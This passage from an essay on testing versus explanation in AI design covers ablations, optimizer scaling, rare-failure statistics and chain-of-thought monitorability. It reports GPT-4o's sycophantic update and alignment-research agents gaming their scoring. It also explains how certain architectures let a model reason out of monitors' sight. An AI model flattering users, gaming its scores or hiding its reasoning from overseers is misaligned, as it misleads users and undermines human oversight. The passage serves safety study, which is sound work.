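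In the 2026 update, Zhao and colleagues tested 19 mostly newer changes on larger models and came to a similar conclusion. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that two changes improved the 1.2-billion-parameter model and five made it worse. When they retrained some of the designs at 3 billion parameters, all seven of the promising designs that finished training still beat the baseline, but their order changed. Softpick, a change to attention that had been the best at the smaller size, fell to sixth. HybridNorm, the other clear winner at that size, could not finish training.

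Zhao and colleagues also found that the choice of score can hide a large effect. When they replaced a standard step in attention with a simpler function, the sigmoid, the loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy on the 12 benchmarks fell by 16 percentage points. Another change to attention raised the loss by 3% and lowered average accuracy by 6 points. Changes to other parts of the network didn't show this mismatch, so the loss is still a useful measure, but someone running an ablation can't tell from the loss alone when it understates a drop in accuracy.

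### Gains that depend on scale

Running ablations on small models is a reasonable way to save computation if a component helps by the same factor at every size, but the benefit of the most important components may vary with size. Earlier researchers had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of that reduction.

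One ablation study varied one component of a small Transformer at a time, including its activation function, normalization and optimizer, and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered that amount by less than a factor of two. The study also compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, previously the leading type of language model. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. The gains overlapped, as they do when either of two components is enough to provide the same benefit.

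Less than 10 out of 22,000 left nearly everything unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew as the target became harder, from 7.9-fold at a modest loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extended to the training budgets typical of notable models in 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the trend gives a factor of 352 for the early Transformer. A better rule for dividing a budget between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds a factor of 3.7. The components that help equally at every size contribute about 2.6. The total is 3,360, and since the factors multiply, each one's share depends on its logarithm:

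$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3{,}360} \approx 0.88$$

By this estimate, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress, and all the others for roughly 10%. An engineer who compared a Transformer with an LSTM only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value.

The exact figures are uncertain. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budgets involve many thousands of times more computation. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and 22,000 is still 6.5 times their total. The direct measurement, in which the advantage more than tripled within the range they tested, is much more reliable than the extrapolation.

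Other gains seem to shrink with scale. Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer's settings until no change improved the result. They measured an optimizer's speedup by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. Researchers had claimed that several of the optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of as separate numbers. Their speedup fell from up to 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. Lion, the optimizer that a program found, performed about as well as AdamW but did relatively worse as models grew.

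From these results, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA, along with models of up to 72 billion parameters that use only some of their weights for each word, and Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working well with very large batches that made AdamW worse. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon. The NVIDIA team used different amounts of data and different batch sizes, so its results don't contradict what Wen and colleagues measured on smaller models. But they are a reason not to rely on a trend when nobody knows what causes it.

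A single experiment can support opposite conclusions. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models from the same starting weights, one with Muon and the other with AdamW. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both models received the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on the language models when training time was equal, because Muon's standard code spent more than half of the time on the optimizer's own calculations. Faster code would reduce that time, so the equal-time result depends partly on the software they used.

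### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these examples, a misleading ablation would have slightly reduced accuracy or wasted some computing time. OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The version it rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025 was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some used it for deeply personal advice.

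OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it before release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had "looked beneficial individually". One added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. In some cases the model's memory of past conversations also contributed, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

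The warning signs before release were weak. The automated evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but its release process didn't test for it. The company gave the evaluation results and user feedback more weight than its testers' impressions.

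By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the release "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement, and it planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

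The changes seem to have behaved differently in combination, and OpenAI's account supports this. But OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, and it passed. If OpenAI had trained a model for every possible combination of the changes and run the same tests on each, the sycophantic one would probably have passed again. Its trial with users counted thumbs-up clicks among its measures, so it judged the model partly by the same signal that had helped to make it sycophantic. More ablations would have helped only if someone had first decided to measure sycophancy. Asking what kind of answer earns a thumbs-up would have given them a good reason to measure it.

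### What an explanation adds

An ablation can show that a part matters in a particular recipe, at a particular size, for the score that the researchers chose. A good explanation can also indicate when the effect will stop or reverse. An explanation was available for HybridNorm, a design that rescales the numbers before each attention layer but after each feed-forward layer. Researchers had known since 2020 that rescaling afterwards can make training unstable in deep networks, because the variation in a network's internal values grows from layer to layer. HybridNorm improved the smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained, which had 24 layers, but all three attempts to train the larger one, with 28 layers, broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

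The successful ablation gave no sign that the design would fail at 28 layers. The older theory gave engineers a reason to test deeper models before relying on the design, although they could not have used it to predict that 28 layers would be too many. A lower learning rate might have prevented the failure. Even a partial explanation can be useful if it helps people choose which test to run next.

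Researchers can also test an explanation with experiments much like ablations, by varying the supposed cause instead of the whole component. Santurkar and colleagues did this when they kept batch normalization and added noise. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (Frans, Abbeel and Levine, 2025) does something similar for Muon and related optimizers. Muon adjusts each update so that it stretches a layer's input by about the same amount in every direction. A common explanation for its success is that this keeps a few strong directions from dominating. If that fully explained its success, the optimizer with the most even updates should perform best.

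Frans and colleagues measured evenness by dividing the largest stretch by the average one. The ratio was close to 1 for Muon, between 2 and 3 for SOAP and about 12 for Adam. Muon's updates were the most even, but SOAP reached the lowest loss, at 2.939, compared with 2.964 for Muon and 2.982 for Adam. Making Muon's updates more exact didn't close the gap with SOAP. They then compared three pairs of optimizers in which only one of each pair divided every entry of the update by a running measure of its usual size. That optimizer had the lower loss in every pair, including when they added the step to Muon.

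Evenness therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. The experiment identified another ingredient that matters but didn't establish why. Signum, which keeps only the sign of the averaged gradient, much as Lion does, did worse than Adam. Theorists have been trying to explain why discarding the gradient's size helps Lion, but it may not help on models like these.

Theory can also change what an experiment finds. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that Muon's advantage had faded on larger models because researchers had chosen the wrong settings. A wider layer adds up more numbers, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network can be too high for a wide one. The paper derives how the rate should change so that each update alters a layer's output by a similar amount at any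 width. With Adam, the rate should halve when the width doubles, but for the inner layers of a network trained with Muon it should stay roughly constant, because Muon already controls how far each update stretches its input.

With these rules and a similar one for the pull towards zero, Muon was about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues reduced both of Muon's settings in proportion to the width, which works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient at the largest size. Poorly scaled settings may partly explain the decline that Wen and colleagues saw, since they adjusted Muon's learning rate as models grew but not its pull towards zero. Without the theory, an experimenter could have attributed the smaller advantage to Muon itself rather than to a badly chosen setting.

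The rule for the learning rate is better justified than the rule for the pull towards zero. It follows from a calculation that assumes very wide networks, so we know it can fail at realistic widths. The rule for the pull towards zero came from earlier experiments, and Qiu and colleagues list the reason it works as an open question. This second rule matters about as much to Muon's results as the first, but nobody can yet calculate the size at which it will stop working.

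## Whether testing can replace explanation

If engineers tested the rule for Muon's pull towards zero at every size they meant to use, nobody would have to calculate where it stops working. Empirical validation means accepting a design because it passes tests, without an explanation of why it works. Medicine has long relied on it, and deep learning has relied on a looser version. It is weakest when failures are rare, when a design was chosen as the best of many candidates, or when people use a design in conditions they didn't test. Each of these problems has a partial remedy.

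### Rare failures

A system that fails in a fraction $p$ of independent trials has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of getting through $n$ trials without a failure. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

About 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. The operating hours that IEC 61508 requires before a component counts as proven in use come from the same calculation. In drug safety the calculation is called the rule of three, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews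 of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a failure rate of 0% means very little if the developer doesn't publish the number of trials.

Collecting 30,000 answers from a chatbot is feasible, but testing whether a training method occasionally ruins a model takes a whole training run per trial. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times to measure noise. Three runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 63%.

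The classic paper on this problem is about software for aircraft and other dangerous machinery. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what an engineer with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after running it for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

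$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would have to run for a billion hours without a failure in testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

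Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because testing finds the frequent ones first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

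Anyone who is confident in such a system must therefore have been confident before the tests began. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million before testing. They list some reasonable sources of prior confidence, including simple designs, small changes to a trusted product and a well-understood theory of how the system behaves. This is a good argument for wanting an explanation, but it doesn't show that an explanation would be enough. They thought that even all of these sources together would fall far short of the most extreme requirements for complex software.

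Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Computers had become so cheap that engineers could run far more simulated tests, so more of the remaining doubt concerned whether the simulation and the software that checked the results were correct. They also corrected some readers' belief that they had set a universal numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

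A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures but much weaker evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, the odds that it misbehaves 1% of the time rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of nearly 14. The same result lowers the odds that it misbehaves 0.1% of the time rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter.

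Kaur also shows that a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide far more evidence than a larger test. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers from a benchmark designed to detect a failure rate of 0.1%. People who understand how a component could cause harm can more easily design such an attack, so explanation can also reduce the amount of testing needed.

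The same clean record can support different claims. Some evaluations divide a dangerous task into steps and start an AI agent at each one, to see whether it can reach the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails all ten attempts at each step of a four-step task. They calculate, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Giving an agent a new memory component could move it from the first case to the second without changing its test results.

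### Making rare failures common

Testers can look for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely answer to each. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

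To avoid collecting so many samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. They sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It took only 500 samples to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

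In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the answers, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from a small model, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters.

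This is a strong reply to the problem of rarity, but only for failures that somebody has already thought of. Testers must define the harmful event and have access to the model's internals. The result applies only to the request they tested, and Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of requests to the much larger number that a model will receive in use, assuming that future requests will resemble those in the test.

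### The best of many scores

A search that tries many designs also has to allow for luck. Suppose an AI system invents 150 training methods, all of them useless, and tests each one once. Each measured gain is pure noise, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 150 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.64 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to gain about

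$$2.64 \times 2 \approx 5.3 \text{ points}$$

A paper that described only the best-scoring method would look convincing, because a single useless method has only a 0.6% chance of appearing to gain 5 points or more. Among 150 useless methods, though, the chance that at least one does so is 61%. Even if the test was sound, the score is misleading because the researchers used it to pick the method.

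Testing the winner again with new random seeds and new test examples fixes this, because a useless method gains nothing on average from the new noise. Four new runs would reduce the noise in the average to 1 point, so a real gain of 5 points would be obvious and an imaginary one would almost certainly disappear. This would add four runs to the original 150.

If researchers can't afford a fresh test, they can at least discount the winner's score. Suppose the true gains of the methods in a search vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

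$$\text{expected true gain} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{measured gain}$$

With 2 points of noise and true gains that typically vary by 1 point, a measured gain of 5 points suggests a true gain of only 1. If true gains vary by 2 points, the same measurement suggests a true gain of 2.5. Researchers seldom know $\tau$, which is one reason to prefer the fresh test.

Test examples stay fresh only until researchers use them to choose between designs. If the design that won the search fails and researchers try the runner-up on the same examples, and then the next design, the examples gradually become part of the search. This happens whether people or automated systems do the searching, so a rule requiring more retesting after a larger search would apply equally to both, though an automated system's logs would make the rule easier to enforce.

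Testing is a better remedy than explanation for methods that win by luck, because people and language models can usually think of a plausible reason why such a method should work.

### An alignment method that worked on small models

Fresh examples from the same source can't show whether a design will work somewhere else. The best-documented case involving AI-found designs is an Anthropic study of automated alignment researchers, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). These agents worked on a problem that may arise if people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A model with 0.5 billion parameters stood in for the human supervisor, and a model with 4 billion parameters was its student. The agents had to train the student well using only the supervisor's error-prone labels.

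The study measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If $S_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's score and $S_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the student achieves after training on correct labels, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{student}} - S_{\text{weak}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{weak}}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the bad labels did not lower its score. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would score 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would score 79.4%.

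The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, but they shared findings and code. They improved faster when the researchers gave each one a different direction to explore, because otherwise they soon concentrated on a few ideas.

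Part of the gap may come from selection, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, though they never saw the correct labels directly. They also gamed the scoring in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and found new ways after the researchers tried to prevent this. On mathematics and code, some methods that merely exploited patterns in the data passed tests on a different set of questions, which researchers often use as a safeguard. Wen and colleagues concluded that future work should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

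They applied two ideas from the chatbot task to checking mathematical answers and checking computer code, allowing themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. The idea with the best score on the original task worked on both new tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. That idea relied on what the student could predict before training, and the student was much worse at predicting which code was correct.

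The team then tried one of the agents' best methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method prompts the untrained student, in several wordings, to pick the better of two answers. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example and combines the student's and supervisor's choices into corrected labels. It trains the student on these labels, then uses the student's new predictions to correct them again. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

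According to the team, the untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspected they had asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they had tried only a forced choice between A and B. A model that could reason before choosing might have done better. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the method can't work on large models, but it shows that a score of 0.78 on small models didn't guarantee any gain on large ones.

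Neither failure took much theory to understand. Both methods relied on the untrained student already having useful knowledge, and the student had too little of it in code and in the production trial. Anyone who had recognized this requirement could have measured the student's preferences before running a full trial. The explanation for the production trial's failure is still only an untested rationale, because nobody has reported a run with stronger preferences.

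### SwiGLU in long training runs

A person designed SwiGLU, and it passed years of tests, but it had a flaw that short training runs could not reveal. The flaw appeared in training with FP8, a format that saves time and memory by storing each number in eight bits instead of the sixteen used by BF16, the usual format for large models. *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) reports training models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 20 times as many as earlier FP8 runs had used. Training became unstable in a way that nobody had seen in those shorter runs.

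They traced the problem to the multiplication that seems to give SwiGLU most of its advantage. During long training, the weights behind the two factors can come to line up, so that both produce nearly the same number $z$. For large positive $z$, Swish leaves the number almost unchanged, and the product is then

$$\text{Swish}(z) \cdot z \approx z^2$$

An input of 10 becomes about 100, and an input of 100 becomes about 10,000. Eight bits can represent only a few distinct values, so a very large number either exceeds the format's range or forces the software to round the other numbers too coarsely. Fishman and colleagues showed, mathematically and in experiments, that this amplification develops only over long training.

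Knowing the cause let the researchers design a fix called Smooth-SwiGLU, which keeps the large values under control without changing the function that the layer computes. With this fix and a change to how the optimizer stores its numbers, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model in FP8 that matched one trained at the usual precision, and training was about 34% faster.

Engineers can also treat the symptom. *InfiX-V1* (2026) capped SwiGLU's values partway through training, after the loss jumped. *PowLU* (2026), by Jiang, Feng and colleagues at Ant Group, tried capping in FP8 and found that it delayed the jumps but didn't prevent them. The team then designed an activation function that grows almost in proportion to large inputs instead of with their square, and training became more stable. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because they swapped the activation functions into a model that was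 already partly trained.

The explanation also covered only part of the problem. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites later work showing that gated units in general and a common placement of normalization layers both amplify extreme values. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied another failure that appears only late in training. They traced it to rounding errors in the model's final layer and prevented it by using a simpler optimizer for that layer.

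SwiGLU gives mixed support for requiring explanations before use. Someone might have predicted the trouble from the formula, since multiplying two similar large numbers produces a much larger one. But nobody seems to have recognized the practical consequence until a long training run went wrong, and by then many language models had used SwiGLU successfully. Waiting for a full explanation would have kept a useful component out of those models. The failure was also easy to notice because the loss rose sharply.

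### A circuit that depended on its chip

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced an even stranger design by testing alone. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), a program evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It loaded each candidate onto a real chip, measured how well it worked, and bred new candidates from the best. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), after thousands of generations the program found a circuit that could distinguish the tones without a clock, the steady signal that normally keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step.

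Some parts of the circuit seemed to do nothing, but the circuit stopped working properly when they were removed. A few of these parts had no wired path to the rest of the working circuit, so an ablation could show that they mattered but not how they affected it. The circuit relied on physical properties of the chip that designers normally ignore or try to suppress.

Each score in such a search is evidence about one chip in one laboratory. Two chips of the same model differ slightly, and a difference too small to matter to an ordinary digital circuit could break one that depends on it. It would be sensible to test every candidate on several chips at several temperatures, but the tester would first have to suspect that the chip or the temperature mattered, and scores from a single chip give no reason to suspect it.

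Software designs don't depend on silicon in quite this way, but the method that failed on Sonnet 4 similarly depended on a feature of its test environment that nobody had listed as a requirement. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and new ones afterwards, which is equivalent to using several chips.

### When testing is enough

Testing alone is easiest to justify when a failure does little harm, can be reversed and is quickly visible. Most activation functions and optimizers roughly meet these conditions in ordinary use. If one makes the training loss jump, engineers can return to a saved copy of the model and try something else. The wasted computing time may be expensive, but nobody outside the project is harmed. Requiring an explanation first would delay many good designs to prevent mistakes that people would soon notice anyway.

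OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o only partly met these conditions, because restoring the old model could not take back the advice people had already received. A reward that taught a model to hide its mistakes would be worse, because people might never notice the failure.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes two ways of checking an AI system's research. People can judge the output, by reading or testing it, or they can judge the process that produced it, for example by studying how the system behaves on problems where they know the answer and predicting how it will behave where they don't. Most real evaluation mixes the two. An engineer is judging output when she retests an optimizer that an AI system found, and judging the process when she accepts it because the system's last twenty optimizers were good.

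A good track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses. An observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that it succeeds again at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After twenty successes, the chance that the next case fails is about 5%, which may be acceptable for optimizers that somebody will test anyway. This estimate assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, which Littlewood and Strigini thought would often be false for new software.

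How far people can rely on judging output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes some work as "number-go-up", where the only question is whether a score improved. The agents in the weak-to-strong study worked on a problem of this kind. In normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment supports a hypothesis, and he thinks they have a fairly good record of this. Conceptual research is harder, because people can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs and have to think the question through. He is optimistic about automating the large part of alignment research that resembles normal science, and he hopes this automated work can help people evaluate the rest.

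Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, and their argument doesn't require AI systems to sabotage anything. They say that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a more capable model in real use. Training AI agents to satisfy human reviewers will tend to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't.

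Combining many results can make this worse. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be more common when copies of the same model do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study, cites their work and notes that its own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

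In most fields, people eventually discover such mistakes because later experiments fail or products break. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't safely depend on this, because people might discover the mistake only after a company had released a dangerous model. If they are right, a clean test record is least reliable for the designs whose failure would matter most. Reviewers can misjudge an explanation too, but one that predicts where a method will fail at least gives them something to test before release.

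## Architectures that let a model reason out of sight

People can judge from an architecture, before anyone trains the model, how much step-by-step reasoning the model could do without writing any of it down. This matters for safety because overseers rely on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Companies have other AI models read that text for signs of cheating, sabotage or misuse. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, asked developers to consider how their design choices affect monitorability. Monitorability is how well overseers can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and whether it will cause harm.

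### Why a Transformer has to write things down

A Transformer chooses each token by running the text so far through its layers once, from first to last. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones, but not those of the layers above. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can do in one pass when each step needs the result of the one before. The model can also do a huge amount of work in parallel during that pass, but this doesn't raise the limit.

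Only the token chosen at the top layer goes back to the bottom, where it becomes part of the input for the next pass. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model with 60 layers can do one step per layer. The model needs 17 passes, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least 16 times before it can answer, and an overseer can read each one.

Some long calculations have shortcuts, so a model may need to write less than this suggests. But Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, certain problems, including some kinds of planning, have no shallow solution however much work happens in parallel.

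Designers can build models that reason without writing their reasoning out as text. In Meta's COCONUT method, the model skips choosing a token and passes its final internal state, a long list of numbers, straight back to the first layer. It can do this for many passes without producing any text. A looped Transformer is a milder change that runs the same layers several times before each token. A model could also save internal states in a memory and read them back in later conversations. AI researchers sometimes call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

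### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how much reasoning a design lets a model do out of sight. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of computation between one readable point and the next. Counting layers gives a rough measure. In a standard Transformer with 60 layers, the count restarts at every token, so the depth is 60 however many tokens the model writes. Running the layers twice before each token raises it to 120. If the model feeds its internal state back 10,000 times instead of writing 10,000 tokens, the depth can reach $60 \times 10{,}000 = 600{,}000$.

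| Design with 60 layers | Longest unreadable run, in layers |
|---|---|
| Standard Transformer, any number of tokens | 60 |
| Layers looped twice before each token | 120 |
| Recurrent layers that carry a state along 10,000 tokens | about 10,060 |
| Final state fed back 10,000 times | up to 600,000 |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | no fixed limit |

The recurrent design in the table passes a state from a layer at one token to the same layer at the next. Information can move to higher layers or later tokens but never back to lower layers, so the longest chain of reasoning steps grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens, rather than their product. A memory that lasts between conversations puts no fixed limit on the chain, because the model can continue its earlier reasoning in each new conversation and save the result.

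Layers differ between designs, so the exact definition counts simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It treats the whole computation as a circuit built from these operations, with some points marked as readable:

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\ \min_{C}\ \big(\text{length of the longest path in } C\big)$$

Here $u$ is any readable point, and $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $u$ from the readable points before it. Taking the minimum prevents a company from changing the result by drawing the boundaries between layers differently. The size limit excludes circuits that just store the answer to every possible input in an enormous table. A circuit can add up $n$ numbers in about $\log_2 n$ steps by adding pairs in parallel, so 4,096 numbers take 12 steps.

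Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out a bound by hand:

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length adds only 20. They also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its results for the Gemma 3 models were about 28% higher than the hand calculations. It needs only the architecture, so people can use it before training starts.

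### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears there, or considering what training has encouraged the model to put there. The first method requires a trained model. At the research group Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second into tests that a reviewer can apply in advance. A model's output counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets these conditions:

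1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
2. The output consists only of tokens that the model learned in that way, without invented symbols or internal numbers.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

They add that training must not send gradients back through the output. Ordinary training doesn't, because choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step. If gradients could pass through, training could make many tiny changes to the output that help the next pass but mean nothing to a reader.

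The tests exclude some designs that look readable. One method trains a model to reason in extra tokens that have no assigned meaning, which fails the second test. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a system that translates each internal state into a passage of English text and back. If the passage were long enough to preserve the state almost perfectly, the words could become an arbitrary code, which would fail the third test.

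For a standard Transformer with $L$ layers, internal states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate

$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens has a depth of $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Doubling the width would add only 240. Looping the layers twice would double the depth to 10,320, and feeding the state back 10,000 times would raise it to about 52 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000. Ordinary growth is therefore easy to distinguish from extensive feedback, but harder to distinguish from a little looping.

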